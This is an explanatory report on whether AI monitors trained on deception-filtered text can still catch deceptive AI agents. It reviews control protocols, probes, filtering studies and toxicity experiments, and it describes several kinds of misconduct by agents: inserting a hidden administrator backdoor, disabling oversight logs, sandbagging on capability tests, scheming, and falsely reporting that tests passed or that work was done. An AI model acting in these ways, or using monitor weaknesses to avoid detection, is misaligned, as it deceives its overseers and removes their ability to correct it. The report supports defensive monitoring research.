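# Whether AI monitors trained on deception-filtered text can still catch deceptive AI

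## What does a monitor do, and what would filtering take out of its training?

A monitor is an AI model that reads the outputs, actions or reasoning of another AI model and flags what looks suspicious. Developers use monitors because language models increasingly work as agents that run programs, send messages and edit files for long stretches without a person checking every step. Some researchers have proposed removing text about deception, manipulation and misbehaving AI from language models' training data. They hope that a model that has read less about deceiving will deceive less often, or less well. But monitors are language models too, and one trained on the filtered text might recognise deception less well than one trained on the unfiltered text.

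### The model that works and the model that watches

A language model learns in two broad stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe this as the initial and most compute-intensive stage of development. Post-training then uses further examples and rewards to turn the pretrained model into an assistant, an agent or a monitor. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, make the strong claim that pretraining gives a model its capabilities more or less indiscriminately and post-training only draws them out in a usable form. If they are right, a gap in the corpus matters a good deal, because post-training has less to draw out.

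The policy model is the capable model that does the work and is being monitored. The monitor can be much simpler. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a language model plus a prompt. In one of the paper's test settings, an agent is asked to add a storage bucket to a cloud system and also has a secret instruction to insert an administrator backdoor. The monitor receives the transcript of requests, tool calls and tool outputs, but not the secret instruction or the agent's private reasoning. It writes out its own reasoning and then gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. Other monitors do read the agent's reasoning, but the paper leaves it out because a model's stated reasons can be illegible or unfaithful to what drives its behaviour.

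After a high score, the system may call for an audit, defer the action, or have the policy model try again. *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of how to improve monitors, concludes that the safety of the whole arrangement therefore depends on the monitor's quality. Two rates describe that quality. The miss rate is the share of deceptive cases that the monitor fails to flag, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest cases that it wrongly flags. Because deception is probably rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. If 10 transcripts in 10,000 are deceptive, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% would raise about 100 false alarms, ten for every deceptive transcript. Any comparison of monitors therefore has to hold the false-positive rate fixed and compare miss rates. A monitor that had read little about deception could miss real deception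 or flag harmless oddities.

Nearly all the oversight methods that *Back to Basics* reviews rely on a trusted model, which its developers judge unlikely to be working against them. This is usually a weaker model, because the strongest one available might itself be deceiving its developers, and OpenAI expects stronger models to be better at this (*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025). Cost is another reason to use a weaker monitor. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends that a cheap monitor look at everything first and pass the unclear cases to more capable and expensive ones. So the monitor usually starts at a disadvantage, and anything it loses through filtering adds to that disadvantage.

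Some monitors are probes, simple classifiers that developers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to detect a property such as "this statement is false". *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on long agent transcripts and found that the strongest outperformed text-only monitors that cost orders of magnitude more to run. A probe on the policy model can use only what that model has learned to represent. Filtering the policy model's training text could therefore weaken the probe, even if every separate monitor was trained on unfiltered text.

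### What counts as deception

Bengio and colleagues define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal. They assess the capability by its observable outputs and effects, so they don't need to settle whether an AI system has beliefs or intentions of its own. One of their examples is a game-playing AI that failed to answer another player and then said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. According to OpenAI, the most common form of deception in everyday use in 2025 was models claiming to have completed tasks they had not done. *Telling FIBS* cites more serious incidents from 2026, in which agents escaped their test environments, hacked companies and governments, and attempted to mislead people.

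Scheming is narrower and means that an AI covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend while appearing to comply. OpenAI compares it to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and covers his tracks, so that he looks as lawful as an honest colleague and more effective. Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability on a test or task. In experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would trigger restrictions on their deployment. Manipulative persuasion changes what people believe or do without their full awareness or understanding. A chatbot that sold a lonely user a subscription by quietly playing on their fear of being alone would be manipulating them even if every sentence it wrote was true, and a monitor that only checked for false statements would miss it.

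Filtering could lower the policy model's propensity to deceive (how often it tries) or its capability (how well it deceives when it tries). A lower propensity would leave fewer cases for the monitor to catch, and a lower capability should make the remaining ones easier to catch. The monitor's own task is closer to a capability, since it has to recognise deception whether or not it tends to deceive itself.

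### Three kinds of text

"Deception-filtered" could describe three rather different corpora, and a monitor would lose something different in each case.

Ordinary human deception appears in court reports, histories, novels, accounts of negotiations and a fair amount of the news. A model can learn from such text what lying looks like to an observer, such as an account that shifts under questioning or a contractor who bills for work he never did. The contractor's false bill is similar to an agent's false claim to have finished a task. Removing all this text would also remove much of the corpus's information about what people know, want and conceal, and a developer seems unlikely to do it thoroughly.

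A smaller body of text teaches manipulation, such as guides to writing phishing messages or scripts for high-pressure selling. It sets out the steps of a trick in order, which helps both people carrying out the trick and people trying to interrupt it. It may be partly possible to teach the second use without the first. *AVCORP* (2026) is a set of 5,000 utterances from a game in which some players secretly belong to an evil side. All the reasoning in it comes from an investigator who forms and revises suspicions, and none of it is a plan to deceive. A filter that removed text by subject would remove such material along with the manipulation guides, while a filter that took account of whose perspective the text is written from could keep it. No one has yet tested whether detectors that learn from AVCORP work outside the game.

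AI discourse is text about AI systems and how they behave. It ranges from fictional depictions to technical papers on scheming, as Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) note in *Alignment Pretraining*. A monitor could learn things from it that examples of human deception don't cover, for instance that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. One of the secret tasks in the work by Storf and colleagues is to disable oversight logging during a routine code change. A monitor may take this for tidying up unless it has learned why an AI might want the log gone. A policy model could also learn from the same documents what its overseers look for, which is one reason to remove them. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, suggest filtering out research papers that describe effective strategies for scheming, deception and sabotage,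 but those papers are probably also among the best descriptions of what a monitor should look for.

### How a filter works

The filtering tool that takes the least computation is a blocklist, a list of words used to flag documents for removal or closer inspection. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtering out knowledge relevant to biological weapons, used about 6,000 terms fairly specific to the subject. About 90% of documents passed the blocklist immediately. In the two-stage version, documents with two or more of the terms went to a classifier, a small model that only sorts relevant from irrelevant text. The pipeline handled over 400 million documents and added less than 1% to the computation.

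AI discourse, like biology, has a distinctive vocabulary, so Tice and colleagues could remove it with blocklists alone. One list covered general discussion of AI, and the other covered negative portrayals of intelligent non-human entities, such as HAL 9000. The lists flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced with repeated samples of the remaining text to keep the corpus the same size. Ordinary human deception would be much harder to catch with blocklists, because a lie can use the same words as an honest statement.

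To do that, a developer would need a classifier that judges meaning. Chen and colleagues used one to score every document for harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed every document that scored above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more harmful text but also more harmless text. They compared six methods and found that a classifier's score on test documents was a poor guide to how well it would work as a filter. The classifier that did best on synthetic examples needed too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so they tried it as a second check on documents that a less compute-intensive classifier had flagged. With that check added, filtering no longer reduced the pretrained model's harmful knowledge at all. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. Deception is a vaguer category than weapons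 knowledge, so a deception filter would presumably have at least as much trouble. It would also tend to remove blatant cases and leave subtle ones.

Filters also differ in how much they cut. Document filtering drops the whole text, while token filtering targets only the offending words or passages. Rathi and Radford describe two kinds of token filtering. Loss masking leaves the passage in the model's context but doesn't train the model to predict it, and removal replaces the passage with a placeholder. Suppose a swindler makes a speech in a novel and a detective later exposes its lies. Document filtering would drop the whole novel. Removal would keep the detective's explanation but hide the speech it refers to. Loss masking would keep the speech as context, so the model would be trained to predict the detective's explanation but not the lies themselves. That is close to the training one would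 want for a monitor, but Rathi and Radford worked on medical text, and nobody seems to have tried loss masking on deception.

No filter catches everything, and a model can learn something from the little that remains. Rathi and Radford recall that the early language model GPT-2 learned enough from occasional scraps of French in English documents for users to get some basic French out of it.

### How the monitor comes to share the filter

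Filtering training data for safety is already common. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier laboratories do some basic form of it, and OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions classifiers that reduce harmful or sensitive training content, such as sexual material involving minors. Removing deception would go much further. Outsiders would have trouble telling if a developer went beyond basic filtering, because, according to EleutherAI, the companies that report filtering do not describe their methods or how much they remove.

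A developer that filtered deception out of its main corpus would quite likely use monitors trained on the same corpus. Pretraining is the expensive stage, and a monitor is usually an existing model with a new prompt or some extra training, so few developers would pay for a separate pretraining run for a monitor. Storf and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their monitor, and a third of the transcripts in their test set came from Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model from the same company, though the two models may not have been trained on the same corpus. If the first filtered policy model were monitored by a trusted model from an older, unfiltered generation, the problem would arise only when the developer replaced that monitor with a newer model.

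This gives four possible pairings.

| Policy model | Monitor | How the pairing could arise | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Unfiltered | No deception filtering anywhere | The baseline |
| Unfiltered | Filtered | Developer filters only the monitor, to make it more trustworthy | The monitor's loss alone |
| Filtered | Unfiltered | Developer keeps an older monitor or pays for a separate one | The gain from a weaker deceiver alone |
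| Filtered | Filtered | One filtered corpus serves both | Gain and loss together |

One cannot work out the last row by adding up the two above it. A policy model trained on little text about deception may deceive crudely, and a monitor trained on similarly filtered text may be good enough to catch it. But if such a policy model learned to deceive through trial and error in post-training, its methods might look like nothing in human writing. An unfiltered monitor's broader training would then help it less.

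### The experiment nobody has run

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have pretrained a monitor on a deception-filtered corpus and then tested it on deceptive AI. The closest work is by Tice and colleagues, who pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without AI discourse and asked them 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. These questions test what a model would choose to do, and a model could choose the honest option every time but still fail to notice that another model's transcript was dishonest.

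Cost explains part of the gap. Each of their pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on H100 processors, the chips common in AI data centres. Testing all four pairings would take at least two such runs, with the filtered and unfiltered models each serving as both policy model and monitor. A smaller monitor would need its own runs. Models of this size may also be too weak to carry out an elaborate deception, or to catch one. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as their subject because they could not afford models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. A partial test would be much cheaper. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so another group could post-train the filtered and unfiltered versions as monitors and compare their miss rates on the same transcripts. This test would cover only the removal of AI discourse, and only for small monitors.

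Until someone does this, the evidence is indirect. It comes from models trained on less toxic text or no medical text, models that play deception games, and psychological research on human liars and lie detectors. Results about recognizing toxicity may not hold for deception, because toxicity usually shows in a sentence's wording, while recognizing deception often requires comparing what a model claims with what it did.

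## Do models that read less toxic text recognise toxicity less well?

Models that read less toxic text recognised toxicity less well in the experiments that have tested this directly, although most of the losses were small. Toxic text here means profane, sexually explicit, insulting or threatening text. Developers filter it out so that their models produce less of it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that this filtering can also make models worse at recognising toxicity.

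### Filtering at several strengths

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 language models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one property of the pretraining corpus at a time. They tested toxicity filtering on C4, a cleaned-up collection of web pages from 2019, and the Pile, which combines 22 sources such as books, code, medical papers and chat logs. Perspective, a classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit trained on comments from online forums, scored each document from 0 to 1. The researchers removed every document that scored above a threshold, trying five thresholds from 0.95, which removed only the most blatantly toxic documents, down to 0.3. For C4, they also built an inverse filter, which removed the lowest-scoring documents and so left a more toxic corpus. Every model trained for the same number of steps, even when filtering left a smaller and less varied corpus.

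They tested recognition on three collections of labelled text. Social Bias Frames contains offensive remarks and implied stereotypes. ToxiGen covers subtle hostility towards minority groups, such as microaggressions. DynaHate contains hate speech that people wrote to fool earlier detectors, and they used its third and fourth rounds as separate tests. Each score is the percentage chance that the model rates a random toxic example as more toxic than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50 and perfect recognition gives 100. The table shows the results for C4. The changes in recognition and toxic output are averages over several tests, relative to the model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

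| Documents removed from C4 | Corpus kept | Change in recognition | Score on DynaHate, round 4 | Change in toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (inverse filter) | 92.2% | +1.4% | 85.7 | +15.6% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 84.2 | 0 |
| Score above 0.95 | 97.7% | −0.7% | 83.4 | 0 |
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | 83.9 | −9.0% |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | 82.8 | −23.8% |
| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | 81.9 | −35.0% |
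| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | 75.6 | −52.1% |
| Any word on a list of obscenities | 78.6% | −1.8% | 81.8 | −25.6% |

Average recognition fell with every stricter threshold, including on the Pile, where the loss grew from 0.5% to 2.7%. The inverse filter did better than every other toxicity filter on all four tests. Toxic output fell much further than recognition did, but the two percentages measure different things, so they can't be compared directly.

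The strictest filter on C4 lowered scores on some toxicity tests far more than on others. The score fell from 91.1 to 90.2 on ToxiGen and from 91.2 to 89.4 on Social Bias Frames, but from 89.0 to 82.1 on the third round of DynaHate and from 84.2 to 75.6 on the fourth. ToxiGen fell least, even though its examples are subtle. The large drops were on the DynaHate rounds, which contain text that people wrote to get past a detector. This is a bad sign for monitors, because a policy model that hides its actions is also trying to get past a detector.

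A monitor has to work at a low false-positive rate, where a modest fall in this kind of score can matter more than it seems to. Suppose a detector's ratings of toxic and harmless texts form two bell curves of equal width. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector scoring 84.2 would catch about 18% of toxic texts, and one scoring 75.6 would catch about 9%. The fall on ToxiGen would lower the share caught only from about 34% to 31%. These figures are only illustrative, because real ratings won't follow these curves exactly and Longpre and colleagues did not report miss rates.

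The losses also persisted after the models were trained on the task itself. Before each test, the researchers fine-tuned every model on labelled examples, for 10,000 steps of 128 examples each. All the models received the same fine-tuning, so any systematic difference between them must come from pretraining. A developer with a filtered monitor would presumably hope to make up the gap in the same way, by fine-tuning it on labelled examples of deception. But the toxicity task was fairly easy because the training and test examples came from the same collection, whereas a monitor would have to catch deceptions that its developers had not thought of.

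### How much of the loss is specific to toxicity?

A filter that removes toxic documents also shrinks the corpus, and the smaller corpus might be what makes a model worse at recognising toxicity. Longpre and colleagues have some evidence against this. They also tried a quality filter, which keeps text that resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Its strictest form removed 54% of C4, and recognition of toxicity rose by 1.8%. But a quality filter mostly removes text from which a model learns little, so this result doesn't settle what happens when a filter removes ordinary text.

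Removing one source at a time from the Pile gives a closer comparison. Removing code and mathematics, 19% of the corpus, raised toxicity recognition by only 0.2%. Removing books, 7% of the corpus, lowered it by 1.3%. Removing a similarly sized collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to lowered it by 1.5%, and removing the general web crawl lowered it by 1.9%. Books and web pages had the highest concentrations of toxic text. They are also where a model would read most about people lying to one another, although nobody tested these models on lies.

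All these results could also mean that the filtered models were slightly worse at everything. The same researchers tested their models on a range of question-answering tasks unrelated to toxicity. When they removed documents with toxicity scores above 0.5 from C4, question answering fell by 2.0% and toxicity recognition by 1.8%. The inverse filter raised them by 1.7% and 1.4%. Toxic documents were about two and a half times as long as the average C4 document and scored higher for quality, perhaps because novels contain both swearing and good prose. A toxicity filter therefore removes some of the best writing in the corpus. Toxicity recognition fell clearly more than question answering only at the strictest threshold, where the drops were 5.2% and 2.7%. The two tasks use different measures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the mild filters may not have harmed toxicity recognition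 in particular.

The toxicity experiments lack a control model trained with an equal amount of harmless text removed. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) includes one, on a much smaller corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences made the model less biased and slightly worse at general language tasks. Removing as many non-toxic sentences hurt general performance just as much but didn't reduce bias nearly as much. The study didn't test whether the models could recognise toxicity, but anyone repeating the toxicity experiments could use the same design.

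Chance also affects the scores, because pretraining is so expensive that Longpre and colleagues generally ran each experiment once. They report scores for unfiltered C4 in two places, and these differ by 1.9 points on Social Bias Frames and 1.6 on the third round of DynaHate, though the averages over the four tests differ by only about 0.1. So a gap of a point or two on a single test could easily be noise, but the steady decline in the average across five thresholds and two corpora is harder to attribute to chance.

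### Adding toxic text to a clean corpus

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to the training data instead of removing it. They trained copies of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on mixtures of C4, which served as the clean text, and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two training runs at each step.

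In the detection test, each pretrained model saw four solved examples and then answered "yes" or "no" on whether a ToxiGen text was toxic. The models were not fine-tuned, so the test resembles a prompted monitor like the one Storf and colleagues used. Detection improved consistently as the share of toxic text in the pretraining data rose. This usefully adds to the earlier result because no model here had lost any clean text.

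In Li and colleagues' experiment, the total training text grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens as 4chan text was added, so the models that read more toxic text also read more text altogether. When the models were compared after equal amounts of training, their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, stayed between 31.2% and 32.8%. A general improvement is therefore less likely to explain the gain in recognising toxicity, but guessing on a four-option exam gives 25%, so MMLU is a poor measure of general ability in models this small. No model read an equal amount of harmless forum chat instead of 4chan, so some of the gain could come from reading more informal argument of any kind.

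The group also examined activations inside two of the models, the one trained without 4chan text and the one trained with 25%. Olmo-1B has 384 attention heads, small components that carry information between the words of a text. For each head, the researchers trained a probe to tell toxic from harmless ToxiGen texts using only that head's activations, and tested it on unseen texts. The probes on the model with 4chan text were on average roughly one percentage point more accurate (p = 0.0002, 95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). That model also had more heads on which the probes were very accurate, which matters more for practical use. The p-value compares many heads within two trained models, so it doesn't measure how much the difference would vary if the researchers trained both models again.

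### Why a rare concept may be harder to pick out

Li and colleagues explain their results by how a network stores concepts. A network can represent a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. The further the activations point that way, the more strongly the concept is present. A language model has to represent far more concepts than this space has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles and some overlap, which researchers call superposition. When two concepts overlap, text that expresses one also makes the other appear more strongly present. A concept that rarely comes up in training presumably overlaps most with others, because keeping it separate does little to improve the network's performance in training.

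To measure the overlap, they give each concept *i* a direction *vᵢ* of length one and define its entanglement as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over every other concept *j*.

The dot product of two such directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they coincide. The absolute value is needed because two opposite directions interfere as much as two identical ones, since a rise in one reading always lowers the other.

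Suppose three lines on a flat plane each represent a concept. If every pair of lines is 60 degrees apart, each concept has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of the lines move to within 20 degrees of each other, their concepts each have an entanglement of 0.94. The third line can then be 80 degrees from both, which gives its concept an entanglement of only 0.17. This makes the third concept very easy to read but the other two easy to confuse. In general, with N concepts in M dimensions, the largest entanglement can't be lower than √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)), and it reaches that minimum only if the directions are evenly spread.

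In their toy experiment, Li and colleagues trained a tiny transformer (the standard design for language models) with four layers and a four-dimensional internal representation. The training data came from three simple generators, each of which runs through the same four symbols in its own order and produces four distinct sequences. That makes 12 features in 4 dimensions, so the minimum entanglement is √(8/44), or about 0.43. They reduced the data from one generator and measured the entanglement of its sequences, with ten training runs for each mixture. Features with plenty of data had an average entanglement of about 0.8. Rare features had higher entanglement, which fell sharply towards 0.8 as their generator contributed more data.

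Even the common features overlapped almost twice as much as the minimum, and the network was far from an even arrangement. The experiment shows that rarity alone can make a feature overlap more, since nothing else set the rare sequences apart. It doesn't show that this happens to toxicity in a real language model. Nobody knows how many features such a model has, and for Olmo-1B the researchers relied on the probes instead of measuring entanglement. We would expect better probes if toxicity had become less entangled, but also if the model had simply learned more about toxicity from more examples.

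If toxicity has its own direction, as the geometrical account holds, steering a model away from it should disturb little else. Li and colleagues' results fit this prediction fairly well. They steered models by shifting the activations of 30 attention heads during writing. Without steering, the model trained with 10% toxic text scored 49.5 out of 100 for toxicity on ToxiGen prompts, against 41.4 for the clean model. Weak steering lowered the scores to 16.3 and 36.3, and the two models were then almost equally good at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering lowered the scores to 2.6 and 19.8, but it harmed prediction more in the model trained with toxic text. The advantage of including toxic text shrank when its share went above 10%.

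Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, also worked better on the model trained with 10% toxic text. Its toxicity score afterwards was 27.5, against 38.9 for the model trained on clean text. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the scores differed little (37.6 and 39.3). On this evidence, a developer who keeps toxic text in the corpus and trains against toxic output later could end up with a model that writes less toxically and recognises toxicity better. No one has tested whether the same is true of deception.

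### Safe-only training and harmful requests

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) measured how often models comply with harmful requests, which is further from recognition. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. They then gave all the models the same chat and safety training, followed by harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. The model pretrained on the raw text complied with 38.8% of the harmful requests, compared with 43.8% for the model pretrained only on text that scored 0.

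Maini and colleagues suggest that the second model hadn't learned how to respond to unsafe patterns because it had never been trained on them. That would fit a loss of recognition, since a model can hardly refuse a request as harmful if it doesn't recognise the harm. But a model can also recognise the harm and comply anyway, and the five-point rise doesn't show which happened.

Their next experiment is probably more useful to someone designing a deception filter. They had a language model rewrite moderately harmful documents with an explanation of the harm, instead of deleting them. One page was little more than a caption for a postcard of a lynching, and the model turned it into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Adding such rewrites to the safe text brought compliance down to 33.6%. Dialogues in which an assistant refuses requests, including requests for help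 with fraud and deception, brought it to 25.1%, and essays on why such things are wrong brought it to 20.0%. A deception filter could similarly turn a swindler's script into an account of how the swindle works.

The researchers also inserted a warning marker at random points in harmful passages during pretraining. When the finished model generated text, it discarded continuations that seemed likely to lead to the marker. Compliance fell to about 8%, but it stayed at about 30% if the marker was first introduced in fine-tuning. This is a closer test of recognition, because the method works only if the model predicts the marker where text is harmful. The result again suggests that a model learns to tell harmful text from harmless text better in pretraining than afterwards.

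*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with models of the same size, trained on 600 billion tokens. The researchers introduced the rewrites and refusals at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Before any chat training, the model that had read only safe text was the least safe of the four under ordinary use. The researchers also trained probes on the models' final layer to separate safe from unsafe web text. The probes did better the earlier the material about harm was introduced. The effect was slight with rewrites and refusals alone and clearer when the training text also carried warning markers, which come close to giving the model the label. The two papers share several authors and the same rewritten data, so they don't independently confirm each other.

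### From insults to lies

Longpre and colleagues gave their models at most 128 tokens at a time, around a hundred words, which is usually enough to show an insult. Detecting a lie in an agent's report that "All tests pass and the backup is complete" would take more text, because a monitor has to check the transcript for failed tests or a backup that never ran, and then judge whether the agent knew.

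The difference could make the loss from a deception filter smaller. A model can learn to check claims against a record from code reviews, corrections to news stories and marked homework, most of which a deception filter would keep. The filter would also miss a lot of deceptive text outside AI discourse, so it might resemble the milder toxicity thresholds, at which recognition fell by one or two per cent.

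It could also make the loss larger. A monitor has to find false statements and also tell lies from mistakes, because honest agents make mistakes too. Telling them apart requires the idea that someone may want another person to believe something false, which a model probably learns from stories and reports about people who did. If the geometrical account is right, and deception became rare in the corpus, its direction might overlap more with those of related concepts such as error, fiction and joking. A monitor built on such a model might detect that the backup never ran but attribute this to carelessness. This is a guess, but researchers could test it with existing methods by training probes for lies and for honest mistakes on filtered and unfiltered models, then checking how often each probe responds to the other's cases. Experiments on withheld medical text are more relevant to finding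 false statements, since they test whether a model can identify a subject it has hardly read about.

Model size is the other large uncertainty. The language models in these experiments had between one and two billion parameters, except for the smaller ones in the BabyLM study, and nobody appears to have repeated the recognition tests on a much larger model. A larger model may need fewer examples to learn a concept, in which case the same filter would do less harm. But one result from Longpre and colleagues points the other way. They trained models on web text from different years and found that a mismatch in age between the training text and the test lowered performance, even after fine-tuning on text from the test's period. Performance fell by an average of 0.41 points per year of mismatch for models with 1.5 billion parameters, but by only 0.08 for models with 20 million. The researchers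 suspect the small models lost less because they could not use such subtle information in the first place.

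## Can a model recognise a kind of text that was kept from it?

Rathi and Radford found that models trained on almost no medical text can still tell it from other text nearly as well as models trained on the full corpus. In the toxicity experiments, however, filtering made recognition worse. The difference may be that medical articles are full of words that are rare in the filtered training data, while an insult or a lie need not contain any. Deception is more like toxicity in this respect, although a monitor may need little training on deceptive text for some parts of its job.

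### Telling medical text from other text

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. At each size, they trained one model on the full corpus, one on the corpus without its medical documents, and two with token filters, one using loss masking and the other removal. The filters kept the models from learning medicine. The largest filtered models did about as well as guessing on questions from Indian and American medical exams, and one filtered model's output described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

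To test whether the models could recognise medical text, the researchers fitted a linear probe to each one. For every token, the probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, *w · h + b*, and classifies the token as medical if the result is above zero. A probe this simple can succeed only if the model's activations already separate medical text from other text. The probes on the filtered models were only slightly less accurate than those on the unfiltered ones. The gap was largest for small models trained with token filtering, and it closed as the models grew.

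The probes learned to recognise medical text from about two million labelled tokens. The experiment therefore measured whether a filtered model's activations could be used to detect medical text, not whether the model would notice it unprompted. A developer who wanted a similar detector for deception would need labelled examples of deception.

### Refusing medical questions

A monitor also has to act on what it recognises, and a second experiment comes closer to testing this. Rathi and Radford further trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse common health questions in one sentence and to answer general requests normally. They ran this training with three random seeds and then tested the models on new questions of both kinds.

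The model trained with token removal refused new health questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more general requests. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model trained with document filtering did worst. It refused general requests almost as often as health questions, so it had learned to refuse but not which requests to refuse. It did somewhat better when it only had to produce a single special refusal token, which suggests that part of its difficulty was in writing the refusal rather than recognising the subject.

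Document filtering may have done worse because it leaves many medical words in the training data. About 77% of the documents in the corpus contained at least one medical token, but the document filter classed only 18% as medical. A model trained on the rest would still have seen many medical words in articles about farming or war. Removal hides those words wherever the classifier finds them, so a health question should differ more from the text the model was trained on.

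### Familiar and unfamiliar text

This fits Rathi and Radford's explanation that the filtered models learn to separate tokens they have trained on from tokens they have not. A model can then refuse medical questions by refusing whatever looks unfamiliar, without having learned any medicine. Similarly, someone who can't read Finnish could pick the Finnish letters out of a pile of mostly English post, but couldn't tell which of them were bills.

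If the explanation is right, filtered models should struggle to tell one medical subject from another, since both are unfamiliar. Rathi and Radford tested this with probes that sorted medical preprints into neurology and infectious disease. Models with token filtering did much worse than the unfiltered model, even though they could tell either subject from non-medical text about as well as it could. The document-filtered model didn't have this problem, perhaps because its remaining training data still contained medical words. But all these models had only 61 million parameters, and this gap might close with scale, as the gap in recognising medical text did.

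Rathi and Radford reconcile their results with the earlier ones by suggesting that toxicity is harder to recognise because toxic text mostly uses familiar words in an unfamiliar role. The sentence "vermin have infested the building" could appear on a page about pest control or in a hateful post about a family that has moved in. A toxicity filter would remove the post and keep the page, so the model would be trained on the same words but seldom on examples of their use against people. Rathi and Radford did not test this explanation on toxic text, and the two sets of experiments also differ in their models, filters and tests. Someone could settle the matter by removing medical text from one copy of a model and toxic text from another, then giving both the same kind of probe.

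Rathi and Radford suggest that their results likely extend to filters that remove text about misalignment and scheming. This hypothesis is most plausible for AI discourse, which has its own vocabulary. If a policy model writes in its reasoning that a task might be a honeypot (a test that tempts a model to misbehave), a filtered monitor might flag the passage simply because the term is unfamiliar. But it might equally flag an agent assigned to write documentation for a honeypot test. To tell the two apart, the monitor would have to make distinctions within the subject it was filtered on, as a model trained without medical text would to tell neurology from infectious disease.

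### Two agents report that all tests passed

Suppose two coding agents each finish a task and submit the sentence "all tests passed". The first agent's log shows 48 passes and no failures, while the second's shows 45 passes and three failures. A monitor that reads only the sentence must give both agents the same suspicion score, whatever text it learned from. At best, it can flag some of these reports at random. If it flags 1% of them, it will wrongly flag 1% of the true reports and miss 99% of the false ones.

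The second agent's log contains nothing unfamiliar either. Lines such as "45 passed, 3 failed" are very common in programming corpora. To catch the false report, a monitor has to compare the log with what the agent reported and notice that they don't match.

Fixed rules can do some of this comparison without a language model. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses rules to determine whether an agent called a test program, whether the last run passed, and whether one of its closing messages claimed success without hedging. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) similarly counts runs in which an agent claims that the tests pass but its command log contains no test run. Such rules don't depend on having learned what a lie is, but they are not perfectly reliable. A second, independently written version of the *BOBA*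 rules put the share of attempts that ended with passing tests and a claim of success at 56.3% instead of 61.3%.

Rules like these also fail when the log matches the agent's claim but the work is wrong. In one run that *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces, an agent's own tests gave 32 passes and one failure. The agent decided that its program's current behaviour was correct and ran a larger set of tests, which gave 39 passes and no failures. It then reported that all tests pass, which was true of the tests it had just run, but an independent grader failed the work. A monitor would have to work out whether those tests showed what the user wanted to know, and why the failing case no longer counted.

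In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how well a strong model does this fuller kind of check. They compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. In a separate collection of claims that agents retracted after users challenged them, most overstated success. One agent passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done".

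GPT-6 Astra then received the reports and records in two ways. In the simpler one, it was asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. In the other, it also had a list of eleven ways agents misreport their work, and it checked the claims against the records one by one. The table gives the results for 2,356 claims, converted into miss rates and false-positive rates.

| Instructions to the checker | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
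|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 40.3% | 4.2% |
| List of misreporting patterns and a claim-by-claim check | 13.0% | 2.2% |

A model that can read the whole record may still miss two in five bad claims if nobody has told it what to look for. Some of the improvement presumably came from working through the claims in order, not only from the list. GPT-6 Astra has also probably read a lot about deception, so the experiment doesn't show how well a filtered model would do with the same help.

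### Three parts of the monitor's task

The example suggests dividing the monitor's task into three parts, which probably depend to different degrees on training with deceptive text. No experiment has yet tested these parts separately in models trained on filtered text, so the claims below about filtering are inferences.

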